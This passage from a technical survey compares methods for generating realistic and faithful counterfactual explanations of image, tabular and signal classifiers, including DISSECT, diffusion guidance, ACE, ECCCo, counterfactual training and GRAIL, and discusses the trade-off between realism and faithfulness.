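DISSECT, the method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues propose, trains a GAN specifically to explain one target model. The generator receives an image, the output that the target model should give for the new version, and the number of a concept to change. The concepts have no names in advance, so the generator has to discover them. Its training objective has five terms:

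- The adversarial term rewards realism, as judged by the discriminator.
- The target-model term penalises any gap between the requested output and the actual one, which promotes validity.
- The reconstruction term requires the generator to return the image unchanged if the target model already gives the requested output.
- The cycle term requires that changing an image and then changing it back recovers the original.
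- The disentangling term uses another network, which sees the image before and after a change and must identify the concept. It penalises the generator when two concepts produce similar changes.

The reconstruction and cycle terms keep the counterfactual close to the original. After training, the generator can explain a new image in a single pass, but each target model needs its own generator. Training and evaluating all the models in the paper took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors.

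One experiment used photographs of celebrities and a deliberately biased smile classifier. In the classifier's training data, every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe, and nobody else had either. DISSECT found both shortcuts, with one concept turning the hair blond and the other adding a fringe. Without the disentangling term, the generator learned the same change twice. A separate classifier could identify which concept had changed in 95.0% of DISSECT's images but only 18.7% of those made without the term. The full method's images were, if anything, slightly more realistic, so disentangling the concepts did not reduce realism in this case.

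This depended on the term's weight. When the researchers raised it from 2 to 10, the accuracy of a real-or-fake detector rose from 49% to 98%, so the images became easy to recognise as generated. The correlation between the requested and actual outputs fell from 0.84 to 0.04, while the concepts became hardly any more distinct. Both runs used the same target model and data, so the conflict came from the generator's objective.

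### How good the generator has to be

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also trained DISSECT with GANs of three sizes, then trained the largest again with only the adversarial loss term. The table below reports *FID*, the usual measure of image realism, where lower is better.

| Generator | Correlation of requested and actual output | FID | Accuracy of real-or-fake detector | Concepts correctly identified |
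|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.00 | 111.0 | 100% | 33.3% |
| Small | 0.82 | 51.0 | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Full size | 0.84 | 42.1 | 49.2% | 95.0% |
| Full size, adversarial term only | 0.00 | 7.4 | 49.3% | 33.3% |

The detector could distinguish the small generator's images from real ones but not the full-size generator's, yet the correlation between requested and actual outputs was almost the same for both. Images that are clearly artificial can therefore still move the target model's output in the requested direction. However, the small generator's control was coarser than the correlation suggests. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also measures the mismatch between requested and actual outputs, fell from 2.9 with the small generator to 0.19 with the full-size one. The smallest generator failed on every measure, so there is also a minimum size.

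The generator in the last row has the best FID, but its images have no value as explanations because nothing in its training connected them to the target model. The FID column is the least reliable part of the table. The full-size generator's FID is 42.1 in the table but 11.1 in the paper's main experiment on faces, although its other scores match, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

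### Showing the trade-off

DISSECT combines its criteria in a weighted sum. Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, instead searched for the whole Pareto-optimal set. Plausibility here means realism, and adversarial power is how far the target model's output moves. They took GANs that other researchers had already trained and used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the inputs that control the generated image, such as hair colour or the presence of glasses. Each run evaluated about 5,000 candidates, so producing a set of explanations takes far more computation than DISSECT's single pass, but the method doesn't require training a generator for each target model.

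They explained six classifiers, using one starting image for each. For a classifier of men's and women's faces, the image was a photograph of the actor Viggo Mortensen. Small changes that strongly affected the output mostly scored as unrealistic. Adding glasses or a smile kept the face realistic, while long blond hair moved the output furthest towards "female". In the training data, most people with blond hair, glasses and a smile were women, so the classifier had probably learned that association.

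The conflict was worse when the two classes had little in common. A search that started from a photograph of a fiddler crab and aimed for the label "pyjamas" found no image that was both clearly realistic and strongly effective. The most realistic candidates still had crab legs and resembled pyjamas only in colour. A better GAN might improve the trade-off, but there may be no realistic image that is close to the crab photograph and also shows pyjamas.

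Realism also depends on which images count as real. For a handwritten 4, the search produced digits with pieces missing. Del Ser and colleagues then added a class of partly erased digits to the data and ran the search again. The new counterfactuals scored as realistic under the enlarged dataset, although people would not recognise them as digits.

These results are mostly judgements about a few pictures, and the realism scores come from each GAN's own discriminator. Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained their real-or-fake detector separately because a discriminator's accuracy can be misleading when it has been trained alongside the generator.

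### Steering a diffusion model

A *diffusion model* is a neural network that learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds random noise to real images in small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse each step. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise. At each step, it predicts an average value μ and a variance Σ for every pixel, then uses them to sample a slightly cleaner image.

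To steer the process, researchers shift the average in the direction that makes the desired label more probable according to the target model:

μ′ = μ + s·Σ·∇ log p(y′ | x_t)

Here x_t is the noisy image at step t, and s controls the strength of the push. The gradient ∇ measures how the logarithm of the label's probability changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. Suppose the diffusion model predicts an average of 0.50 for a pixel, with a variance of 0.01, and the gradient is 3. With s = 1, the average moves to 0.53. If the variance were 0.001, it would move only to 0.503. The target model therefore has the most influence where the diffusion model is least certain, which helps keep the result realistic.

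Most target models were not trained on noisy images, so their gradients on such images are unreliable. The usual solution is to give the target model the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished, clean image. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, measured how much this matters. For ConvNeXt, an accurate photograph classifier, 95% of the generated images received the desired label with the clean estimate and only 37% without it. Using the estimate takes more memory, because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion model as well as the classifier.

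Two devices keep the result close to the original image. The process starts from a half-noised version of that image instead of pure noise, which preserves the broad structure, and a penalty discourages larger changes. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, varied this penalty while turning photographs of diseased retinas into healthy ones. With a penalty of 0.7, 27% of the images failed to change the classifier's decision, compared with 14% at 0.5 and 6% at 0.3. At 0.2 the lesions mostly disappeared, but the process also altered the blood vessels, which should have stayed the same.

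Adding disease to a healthy retina was easier, with only 4.1% of those images failing even at 0.7. How much closeness conflicts with validity therefore depends on the direction of the change. A few small lesions can make a healthy retina diseased, but making a diseased one healthy means removing all or nearly all of its lesions. The researchers chose 0.5, which they called "frankly a qualitative judgment". Each image took a little over a minute to generate.

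### Borrowing another classifier's gradient

Even with a diffusion model, an ordinary classifier's gradient can produce changes that people barely notice. Ilanchezian and colleagues found that this method added only faint lesions to images of healthy retinas. A *robust* classifier, which is trained on adversarial examples so that tiny changes to an image do not alter its output, produced much clearer lesions. But robustness reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 90.0%, and balanced accuracy, which weights the two classes equally, from 80.7% to 74.4%.

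*Cone projection* is meant to combine the advantages of both. It follows the robust classifier's gradient unless that gradient points more than 30° away from the target model's, in which case it turns the gradient back to the 30° limit.

Väth and colleagues tested the combination on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with several target models, including an untrained one with random weights. They also checked whether other classifiers assigned each result to the desired class. The distance in the table, LPIPS, compares a neural network's responses to patches of the two images. It matches human vision better than counting pixel changes does.

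| Target model | Gave the desired label | Other classifiers gave it too | Distance from original | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Robust classifier | 84% | 66–76% | 0.38 | 1.87 |
| Random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0.26 | 1.18 |

ConvNeXt's counterfactuals nearly always worked on ConvNeXt itself but often failed on other classifiers. Without cone projection, only 1% to 20% of them worked on the others. Väth and colleagues think this low agreement suggests that ConvNeXt relies on features that don't really determine the class. If so, the conflict comes from the target model, and a better image generator would not remove it. The robust classifier's counterfactuals worked on other classifiers more often, but they were further from the original images and had a worse FID.

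The random network's own gradient carried no information about the desired class, yet other classifiers assigned roughly a fifth of the images it produced with cone projection to that class. The changes must have come mainly from the robust helper. It is therefore uncertain how much of any counterfactual made this way reflects the target model, a problem covered in the next section.

### Filtering the gradient with noise

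ACE, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie published in 2023 as *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, starts from an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to filter it. Each round works as follows:

1. ACE adds a moderate amount of noise to the current image.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise.
3. The target model classifies the cleaned image.
4. ACE computes how the original pixels should change to make the desired label more probable, tracing the gradient back through every denoising step, and updates them slightly.

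The earlier classifier, whose score rises by 5 if every pixel becomes 0.005 brighter, shows why this helps. If ACE adds noise with a typical size of 0.1, the adversarial change at each pixel is only a twentieth as large as the noise. The diffusion model reconstructs what real images usually contain, so it mostly does not restore the change, and little of it reaches the target model. A smile or a different hairstyle is more likely to be reconstructed. The gradient therefore favours changes that the diffusion model can reproduce.

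The filtered image may still differ slightly from the original in every region. ACE finds the regions that changed most, regenerates only those with the diffusion model, and copies the rest from the original. This improves closeness and makes the explanation easier to read, but it can undo part of the change that altered the label. Tracing the gradient through each denoising step takes a lot of memory, so ACE uses only a few steps.

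*Flow matching* often needs fewer steps than ordinary diffusion to turn noise into an image. Each training example pairs a noise sample with a real image, and a network learns the direction and speed of travel at a point on the straight line between them. If a pixel starts at −0.4 and should end at 0.6, the speed is 1.0, so four steps of 0.25 cover the distance. In practice, the lines for different pairs cross and the network learns an average direction, so the learned paths bend, though often not enough to lose the advantage over diffusion.

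A counterfactual search can run this process backwards from a photograph to find the corresponding noise, then run it forwards while adding the target model's gradient to the speed. If the gradient adds 0.1 to the speed throughout, the pixel ends at 0.7 instead of 0.6. Without the gradient, the process would return approximately to the original photograph, so closeness is easier to control than when the process starts from fresh noise. Giving the gradient more weight improves validity but can move the image off the paths the network was trained on, making it less realistic. Flow matching reduces the computation needed, but the trade-off between the criteria remains.

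### What FID rewards

FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. A network trained on ImageNet turns each image into a list of features, and the measure compares the average and the spread of these features in the two sets. For a single feature with averages m₁ and m₂ and spreads s₁ and s₂, it equals

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

The full version also takes account of correlations between features. Identical sets score 0.

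FID suits a generator that creates images from scratch, but it gives overly favourable scores to counterfactuals that keep most of the original pixels. For example, suppose a feature averages 0 for unsmiling faces and 1 for smiling ones, with equal spread. If smiling versions of unsmiling faces are compared with the originals, a method that returns every photograph unchanged gets a perfect score of 0, while one that produces flawless smiling faces gets a worse score of 1, because FID penalises the change that the counterfactual was supposed to make.

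Väth and colleagues computed FID between the original ImageNet images and their altered versions. The random network's images scored better (1.18) than the robust classifier's (1.87), although the random network gave none of its images the desired label and the robust classifier gave it to most of its images. The random network's images had also changed less.

Jeanneret and colleagues proposed a partial solution along with ACE. They split the photographs in half, generate counterfactuals from one half, and compare them with the other, averaging the results over ten repetitions. No counterfactual is then compared with its own original, but a method that changes nothing would still score as well as real photographs, so FID has to be reported with a measure of validity.

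FID's features come from a network trained on ordinary photographs, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues note is poorly suited to synthetic shapes or skin lesions. On their skin images, DISSECT had a worse FID than an earlier method, 27.5 against 23.8, though their detector did no better than chance on either method's images. FID also scores a whole set of images, so it can't identify which counterfactuals are unrealistic. For single images, Vaeth and colleagues suggest measuring how many more bits the generative model needs to encode the counterfactual than the original. This measure works only to the extent that the model has learned the data correctly, and the same model has usually produced the counterfactual.

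In 2025, Bender and colleagues argued in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that existing methods focused too narrowly on image quality and small changes. Based on what an explanation is for, they proposed that counterfactuals should also be faithful to the model, understandable and sufficient. A single realistic image may be faithful and understandable but insufficient, because it reveals only one of several features the model uses, as with the smile classifier and its two shortcuts.

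### Asking ophthalmologists

People who know the subject can judge realism without FID. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko et al., 2025), the published version of the retinal study, describes a test in which six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw sets of three retinal images, two real and one counterfactual, all showing the same condition. They had up to 20 seconds to look before choosing the generated one. Each participant answered 40 questions about images from the diffusion method and 40 about images from an older method, which optimises the pixels directly with the help of a robust classifier.

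Ophthalmologists picked out the diffusion images 36.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They identified 90.4% of the older method's images, which often had wave-like marks around lesions or artificial-looking blood vessels drawn over them. Healthy counterfactuals were easier to spot than diseased ones, possibly because the diffusion model smooths the image while removing lesions and sometimes leaves traces.

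The test makes the method as a whole look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers included only counterfactuals that had changed the classifier's output, and a few participants had co-written the study. The test also measures only realism, and an image can pass as a real retina while showing the wrong signs of disease.

A second experiment therefore asked five ophthalmologists to decide whether 20 real and 20 generated retinas needed referral for diabetic eye disease. They were right about 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones, counting a generated image as correct if they gave it the label the method had aimed for. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial one. The researchers had also chosen generated images that most participants in the first experiment had taken for real. The result shows that the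 method's most convincing images usually contain recognisable signs of the intended condition, and says less about its typical output. (Whether such images help people learn is a separate question that comes later.)

The method did less well on OCT scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. In the 2023 version of the study, ophthalmologists identified counterfactuals more often than chance for every condition, including 66.7% of the healthy ones. In these healthy counterfactuals, normal-looking tissue filled the cavities caused by disease, but the retina remained abnormally thick.

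The diffusion model may have been unable to make such a large structural change. But Ilanchezian and colleagues also suspect that the classifier may have learned to recognise disease from texture and ignore thickness, because its training scans came mostly from people with advanced disease. It would then have classified a thick retina with normal texture as healthy, and the unrealistic image would accurately show what the classifier had learned. Retraining the classifier on scans from every stage of disease, while keeping the diffusion model fixed, would help distinguish the two explanations.

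## Realistic for the data or faithful to the model (2020–2026)

A separately trained generative model can make a counterfactual look real regardless of what the target model has learned. The ImageNet counterfactuals made for a network with random weights raised a similar worry. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) objected more generally that when the knowledge of what real data look like comes from a second model, a realistic counterfactual may reveal more about that model than about the target.

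They illustrate it with a small network that recognises handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy. Three methods each changed an image of a nine so that the network would label it a seven. Wachter and colleagues' search produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original nine. A method that Schut and colleagues published in 2021, which looks for inputs the network classifies with confidence, produced something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which Joshi and colleagues published in 2019, searches the compressed code of an autoencoder, and its image looked much more like a seven. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a seven, so all three have full fidelity, and fidelity can't be used to determine which one best reflects what the network has learned about sevens.

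### Crediting a feature the model never uses

The same problem affects explanations that give each feature a weight. Many methods calculate the weights by removing features and measuring how the output changes, so the weights depend on the values used in place of the removed features.

Suppose the target receives two features, x₁ and x₂, but its output is just x₁. In the data, the two features are always equal. Both average 0, and both are 1 for the applicant whose result is being explained. Her output is therefore 1 instead of the average 0, and the explanation has to divide that difference between the features. A common way to do this is the *Shapley value*, which reveals the features one at a time and averages each feature's contribution over every possible order.

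| Features revealed | Output with independent fill-in | Output with realistic fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Independent fill-in draws the missing value from the whole dataset, regardless of the known value. If only x₂ is known, x₁ still averages 0. Revealing x₁ therefore adds 1 and revealing x₂ adds nothing in either order, so x₁ gets all the credit. Realistic fill-in draws only values that occur with the known one, so if x₂ is 1, x₁ must also be 1. Whichever feature is revealed first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit.

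Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) use independent fill-in by default in *GRAIL* because it isolates what the model uses. They trace the distinction to Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), who treated it as a causal question. Changing x₂ alone would never change the output, so on this view x₂ should get no credit. If x₂ recorded the applicant's race, the equal split would wrongly imply that the bank used race. A lender that has to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal therefore needs independent fill-in.

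The argument for realistic fill-in is that independent fill-in runs the model on combinations of features that never occur, where training did not constrain its output. For example, a second model might output x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂). Since x₁ equals x₂ for every real applicant, this model and the first always agree on them. But independent fill-in gives x₁ a credit of 101 and x₂ a credit of −100, while realistic fill-in still gives each of them half. The 101 is of little use to someone who only wants to understand decisions about real applicants. Realistic fill-in also correctly shows that either feature alone is enough to predict the output.

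It would report the same equal split for a third model that uses only x₂. The three models agree on every real input, so no method that keeps to real inputs can distinguish them. Realism and faithfulness therefore necessarily conflict when two features are perfect copies, because finding out which one the model uses requires an unrealistic input. Real features are rarely perfect copies. A few unusual applicants for whom x₁ and x₂ differ would be enough to show which feature the model uses, though the explanation would then depend heavily on those applicants.

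Grouping the two features also removes the disagreement, because the pair gets a credit of 1 under either kind of fill-in. GRAIL, which explains models of signals such as heartbeats, similarly groups a signal's features into named regions, such as the sharp spike in the middle of a beat. When Menadjiev and colleagues switched from independent to realistic fill-in, the credits of individual features moved by up to 3.3% of the total, but the regions' credits stayed the same to about 15 decimal places. GRAIL's design guarantees this, because a region's total depends only on cases where the whole region is present or missing, and the realistic fill-in uses only correlations within a region. GRAIL doesn't settle how to divide credit between correlated regions.

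### Two definitions and two distances

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual x′ realistic if it could have come from p(x | y⁺), the true distribution of examples with the desired label y⁺. They call it faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x | y⁺), the distribution that the target model, with parameters θ, has learned for that label.

A classifier is not normally used to produce examples, but a distribution can be read into it. Before it calculates probabilities, a neural network gives each label a raw score, called a *logit*. The *energy* E_θ(x | y) of an input for a label is the negative of that score, and inputs with low energy count as probable:

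p_θ(x | y) ∝ exp(−E_θ(x | y))

To sample from this distribution, the procedure starts with a mostly random input and repeatedly applies

x_(j+1) = x_j − (ε²/2)·∇E_θ(x_j | y⁺) + ε·r_j

The middle term moves the input towards lower energy, in steps whose size depends on ε. The last term adds random noise r_j so that the samples don't all end up in the same place. Altmeyer and colleagues ran 500 steps for each sample.

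They then measure two average distances from the counterfactual. Implausibility is the average distance to real examples with the desired label, and unfaithfulness is the average distance to the target model's own samples. Lower is better for both. Average distance only roughly matches the definitions, because it is smallest near the middle of a set, so typical examples score better than merely possible ones. If the real incomes are 20, 30 and 40, an income of 30 has an average distance of 6.7 from them, while an income of 20 has one of 10, although both are real.

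### What ECCCo adds to the search

Altmeyer and colleagues' own method, ECCCo, needs no separate generative model. It looks for the x′ that minimises

classification loss + λ₁·d(x′, x) + λ₂·E_θ(x′ | y⁺) + λ₃·Ω(x′)

The first two terms reward validity and closeness, as in Wachter and colleagues' search. The third draws x′ towards inputs that the target treats as typical of the desired label. This differs from making the label more probable, because that probability depends only on the difference between logits. If one input has logits of 2 for approval and 0 for refusal, its probability of approval is 88%. A second input with logits of 12 and 10 has the same probability, but its energy for approval is −12 rather than −2. Under the formula above, the second input is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable among approved applicants.

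The last term, Ω, penalises uncertainty. It uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a classifier's probabilities into sets of labels with a chosen error rate. The first step is to set aside some labelled examples and score each as 1 minus the probability the target gives its correct label. Suppose the chosen error rate is 10% and 90% of the scores are at most 0.7. The set for a new input then includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. An applicant with a 55% chance of approval gets both labels, and one with a 95% chance gets only "approved". Ω is a smoothed version of the set's size, so a gradient search can reduce it. The target needs no retraining, but some labelled data has to be held back for the scoring.

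The variant ECCCo+ searches only along the directions in which the data vary most. This brings back a little knowledge of the data from outside the model, though much less than an autoencoder supplies.

### Two ensembles, two results

The clearest comparison uses California Housing, a dataset about house prices. Altmeyer and colleagues explained two ensembles of five neural networks each. The first was trained only to classify. The second, a *joint energy model*, was also trained to model its data by lowering the energy of real examples and raising the energy of samples it generated.

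| Generator | Ordinary ensemble: distance from real data | Ordinary ensemble: distance from model's samples | Joint ensemble: distance from real data | Joint ensemble: distance from model's samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 1.13 | 4.04 | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| ECCCo+ | 1.20 | 3.88 | 0.60 | 1.28 |

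For the ordinary ensemble, REVISE produced the most realistic counterfactuals and ECCCo the most faithful. Compared with those from Wachter and colleagues' search, ECCCo's counterfactuals were only 9% closer to the model's samples but 72% further from real data. REVISE did better than the same search on both measures, even though it relies on an autoencoder and the search does not.

The conflict almost disappeared for the joint ensemble. REVISE and ECCCo nearly tied on faithfulness, at 1.39 and 1.40, and ECCCo+ did better than either while nearly matching REVISE on realism. The generators were the same for both ensembles, so changing the model being explained removed most of the trade-off. The joint ensemble was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, at 86% versus 88%. The gap was larger on handwritten digits, where a single joint network reached 84% and a single ordinary network 95%.

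The REVISE row supports the original objection without relying on the faithfulness measure. REVISE's distance from real data was 0.58 for one ensemble and 0.59 for the other, so a reader who saw only its counterfactuals would think the two models had learned equally plausible representations of the data. ECCCo's distance was 1.94 for one and 0.69 for the other.

Only the energy penalty made much difference on this dataset. Removing the uncertainty penalty left ECCCo's distance from the ordinary ensemble's samples almost unchanged at 3.70, while removing the energy penalty raised it to 4.03, almost the same as for Wachter and colleagues' search. Altmeyer and colleagues report that using both penalties usually works best across their datasets.

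REVISE did less well elsewhere. On artificial data with two separate clusters, it changed the target's output in only about half the cases, while every other method always succeeded. The California Housing figures count only valid counterfactuals, so they leave out any such failures. On the digits, REVISE mostly scored well for realism, but many of its images looked poor. The autoencoder reproduced digits well, so it was not the cause. Altmeyer and colleagues had seen better results with larger search steps, so a better-tuned REVISE might have done better in this comparison.

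### Whether the measure favours the method

ECCCo lowers the target's energy, and the faithfulness score measures the distance to samples made by lowering the same energy, so some of ECCCo's advantage on this score is built in. An earlier version, ECCCo-L1, used the score itself as a penalty. Altmeyer and colleagues dropped that version because it was slow and its counterfactuals were often unrealistic.

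ECCCo does not always score better on faithfulness, despite the shared energy. On artificial data arranged in concentric circles, REVISE scored better for all four target models, for example 0.32 against 0.69 for a single joint energy model. These averages include counterfactuals that failed to change the output. A search that only lowers energy can go past the region where the samples lie, and Altmeyer and colleagues noticed that ECCCo sometimes overshoots.

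The appendix also suggests that the unfaithfulness score depends heavily on which samples it uses. With its special penalty switched off, ECCCo-L1 matched Wachter and colleagues' search on the two-cluster data in realism and distance from the original. The two sets of counterfactuals were probably very similar, yet their unfaithfulness scores were 0.09 and 0.24, most likely because the experiment compared each set with different samples.

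A deeper difficulty is that ordinary training does not determine a classifier's energies. It rewards correct probabilities, and adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The amount added can also differ from one input to the next. Two classifiers can therefore give the same probabilities for every possible input but have different energies and produce different samples, so the same counterfactual could count as faithful to one and unfaithful to the other. Joint training largely removes this freedom because it trains the energies directly. ECCCo's 1.94 for the ordinary ensemble might therefore mean that the ensemble had learned a strange picture of the data, or only that its training had not determined its energies.

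A fairer test would train a classifier to rely on a known shortcut, as with the smile classifier that had learned to use blond hair and fringes. Researchers could then check which generator reveals the shortcut, without using energy in the score.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) concludes more broadly that "inducing plausibility at all costs is a misguided paradigm". He still considers realism desirable, but argues that a narrow focus on it can lead people to trust untrustworthy systems. REVISE's counterfactuals were almost equally realistic for two very different ensembles, which is good evidence for this even if one doubts the energy-based score.

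### Training the target to agree with the data

If the target's own picture of the data is the problem, developers can try to improve that picture. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while the model is still learning and use them to correct it. Each round works as follows:

1. The program picks some training examples, assigns each a random new label and searches for counterfactuals of the current model.
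2. It pairs each successful counterfactual with a real example of the new label. Training then lowers the energy of the real example and raises that of the counterfactual, so unrealistic inputs become less typical of the label.
3. It also keeps unfinished counterfactuals in which no feature has changed by more than a small amount. It uses these as adversarial examples to make the model more robust.
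4. The model learns from these two signals together with its ordinary classification task.

As the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples, the two opposing pushes in the second step cancel out. Developers can also protect features that people cannot change, such as age. The program copies the counterfactual's value for a protected feature into the real example before comparing the two, so the model isn't penalised for a difference the applicant cannot control. The paper proves that, for a linear classifier under certain assumptions, this makes the model rely less on the protected feature relative to the others.

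The researchers compared this method with ordinary training on nine datasets, using ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals for both. The table shows the five datasets that were not artificial. Cost here is the distance from the original input to a valid counterfactual that leaves the protected features unchanged.

| Dataset | Reduction in distance from real data | Validity, ordinary training | Validity, counterfactual training | Reduction in cost |
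|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | None detected | 99% | 68% | None detected |
| California Housing | 11% | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| Credit card default | 10% | 100% | 72% | −18% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 100% | 94% | 66% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | 100% | 100% | −35% |

Across the nine datasets, the counterfactuals' distance from real data fell by 16% on average, and the largest fall was 59%, on the concentric circles. The paper's headline figure of up to 90% comes from the same dataset but uses a second measure, which compares the whole set of counterfactuals with all the real examples. The trained models were also much more robust to adversarial examples, and their accuracy on ordinary inputs mostly held up, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially.

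Validity fell on four of the nine datasets. On the credit card data, 28% of the searches no longer found a counterfactual, and the realism figures cover only the successful searches. Altmeyer and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, since the training deliberately removes unrealistic solutions that change the input only slightly, and a longer search would find more of the realistic ones. This defence is reasonable for a researcher studying the model, but an applicant whose search fails gets no advice. The negative costs in the table have a similar explanation, because an image that looks like a seven is further from the original nine than an adversarial image is.

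Protecting a feature did not always reduce its influence. The measured influence of age fell to zero on the credit card data but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit. Even where protection works, other features may act as proxies for the protected one. A lender could also misuse the method by steering its model towards features, such as education, that disadvantaged applicants find hardest to change. The method also makes training longer, although early results suggest that developers can leave it out of the first half.

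Counterfactual training also provides an indirect test of REVISE. When REVISE generated the training counterfactuals, realism usually improved less than with ECCCo, and sometimes it got worse. This fits the objection to separate generative models, because counterfactuals that the autoencoder has already made realistic contain little information about the target model's mistakes. The comparison gives ECCCo an advantage, however, because the training objective and the final test both use energy. Still, the benefit of counterfactual training does not depend entirely on energy, since training on adversarial examples alone, without the energy comparison, also made counterfactuals substantially more realistic on the financial and census data.

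### When a more accurate model gives stranger counterfactuals

The essay *Why Better Models Can Create Stranger Counterfactuals* argues that the more closely a model follows the real structure of the data, the harder it can be to find a realistic counterfactual. Its opening example is a refused applicant who is told that she would have been approved with $1,000 more monthly income and one fewer child. The essay accepts that capturing how features are related helps a model avoid such advice.

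In *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026), Liao, Yoo and colleagues use a classifier that describes each class with its own bell-shaped distribution, including how each feature depends on others, and assigns an input to the class that makes it more probable. They warn in their conclusion that when the classes are well separated, counterfactuals may fall in regions with hardly any data.

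An example with one feature shows why. Suppose approved and refused applicants are equally common, and each group's credit scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is halfway between the two averages, and the nearest counterfactual is on that boundary.

| Distance between the averages | Classifier's error rate | Counterfactual's distance from the approved average | Density there, compared with the peak |
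|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 1 | 61% |
| 8 | 0.003% | 4 | 0.03% |

The second classifier is far more accurate, but its nearest counterfactual describes a kind of applicant who rarely occurs in the data. This happens because the data has a gap and the search stops as soon as the label changes. Any accurate classifier with its boundary in that gap would have the same problem, however well or badly it modelled the data. Continuing the search to the approved group's average involves the familiar trade-off between closeness and realism. The counterfactual would describe a typical applicant, but the change would double from 4 to 8, assuming the refused applicant started at her own group's average.

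Liao and colleagues also require the counterfactual to remain valid if the applicant slightly misses the recommended values. In their experiments, they allowed an error of at most 0.05 standard deviations, which in this example would move the counterfactual only from 4 to 3.95 standard deviations from the approved average.

Liao and colleagues' method and Altmeyer and colleagues' ECCCo also differ on which people a counterfactual should resemble. Liao and colleagues assume that a changed applicant still belongs statistically to the refused group, so they measure distance by that group's spread. Altmeyer and colleagues' definition requires the changed applicant to resemble approved applicants. When the two groups are far apart, no applicant can be typical of both.

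The warning about strange counterfactuals rests on this kind of reasoning, not on an experiment. Liao and colleagues tested their method on data about banknotes, diabetes and radar signals, but they measured computing time and robustness, not realism. The California Housing results are slight evidence against the warning, since even Wachter and colleagues' search gave more realistic counterfactuals for the joint ensemble than for the ordinary one (0.99 against 1.13). In that experiment, though, the searches continued past the boundary until further steps brought almost no improvement, because Altmeyer and colleagues expected counterfactuals near the boundary to be unrealistic.

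### Changing the generator and keeping the model

Counterfactual training changes the model being explained. Menadjiev and colleagues instead swapped the generator inside GRAIL while explaining the same kind of classifier on the same artificial signals. To calculate a region's credit, GRAIL removes the region and fills the gap with a newly generated stretch of signal that joins up with its surroundings. Earlier methods filled the gap with a flat line, an average or noise, which rarely looks like a real signal.

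The faithfulness score is a rank correlation, which is high if the regions with the most credit are also the ones whose removal changes the output most. This test has to remove regions too, so Menadjiev and colleagues ran two versions. One replaced each region with a realistic, generated stretch, and the other used an unrealistic one.

| Generator | Faithfulness on realistic inputs | Faithfulness on unrealistic inputs |
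|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.662 | −0.092 |
| Autoencoder | 0.610 | 0.335 |
| Diffusion model | 0.430 | 0.439 |

Of the three generators, the Gaussian process, a statistical formula for drawing smooth random curves, learns the least from data. The more a generator learned from data, the lower faithfulness was on realistic inputs and the higher it was on unrealistic ones. Menadjiev and colleagues think the learned generators drifted towards the kind of replacement that splicing produces. If so, this trade-off comes from the generator, and a more powerful generative model is not necessarily better for explanation.

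The fall on realistic inputs is weaker evidence than the rise on unrealistic ones. The diffusion model was so slow that it ran with 16 random feature orderings instead of 128 and one noise draw instead of three. Menadjiev and colleagues therefore treat 0.430 as a lower bound and rely only on the ranking in the last column. On realistic inputs, the Gaussian process and the autoencoder differ by 0.052, which is less than the autoencoder's standard error of 0.064.

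The scores also depend on how closely the test resembles the explanation method. In the main experiment on artificial signals, GRAIL scored 0.872 with realistic replacements and −0.184 with unrealistic ones. Integrated gradients, a standard method that follows the model's gradient from a baseline to the input, scored −0.288 and 0.568 respectively. Menadjiev and colleagues warn that methods that remove features by splicing do best on tests that splice. The same warning applies to GRAIL and tests that generate replacements, much as it does to ECCCo and energy.

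On real heartbeats the two tests agreed better. With realistic replacements, GRAIL scored 0.828 and C-SHAP, one of its closest competitors, scored 0.659. With unrealistic replacements, GRAIL scored 0.374 and C-SHAP 0.402, though the best of the other methods reached 0.517. The Gaussian process also fitted the heartbeats better than the artificial signals, whose backgrounds are random noise that a smooth curve fits poorly. The "realistic" inputs in the generator comparison were therefore not especially realistic. Nobody has yet repeated the full comparison on heartbeats, where the inputs would be more realistic.

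## Explanations judged by what a reader learns (2019–2026)

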